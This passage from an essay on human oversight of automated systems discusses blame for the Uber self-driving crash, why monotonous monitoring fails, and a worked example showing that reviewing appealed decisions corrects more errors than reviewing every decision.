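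Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The operator could have put her phone away, and a more attentive person might have prevented the death. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if it is so dull that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. The operator seems to bear part of the blame because she went further and chose to watch a show. Elish's criticism applies to the rest of the blame, because the criminal case held only the operator responsible.

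Blaming the operator also affects safety. A conviction gives other operators a reason to pay attention, but it gives the company little reason to monitor them better or make the task less monotonous. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the whole arrangement after a failure. If an operator misses a critical alert, the organisation should ask why she had so many alerts to deal with.

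### What a person with real authority adds

One reply to these criticisms is that catching errors isn't the only reason to have a person review decisions. If a system refuses someone a benefit, she may want to explain her circumstances, hear the reasons and get the decision changed. A program can confirm that her income exceeds a limit, but it can't decide whether the limit should apply to a case its designers never considered. She can also hold a person responsible for the outcome, though the manager who decided to use the system would often be a fairer choice than the reviewer.

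Letting people contest decisions can also make review more accurate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. People appeal half of the wrong decisions and 1% of the correct ones. As in the opening section, the reviewer catches half of the errors they see and overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

| What she reviews | Cases | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned |
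|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10,000 | 100 | 196 |
| Appeals only | 198 | 50 | 2 |

Reviewing every decision does more harm than good, while reviewing only appealed decisions corrects 50 errors and introduces two. Appeals are a useful way to select decisions for review because the people affected often have information that the system lacks. They can also bring new evidence, which should help the reviewer tell right decisions from wrong ones.

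Appeals don't catch errors in people's favour or errors that the people affected don't know about. The EDPS notes that people may not realise that a system made a decision about them, and says organisations must explain decisions well enough for people to challenge them. For brain scans, an appeal would usually come too late. The person who hears appeals also needs the freedom that the Polish advisers lacked. If her manager counts every reversal against her, appeals provide only nominal oversight.
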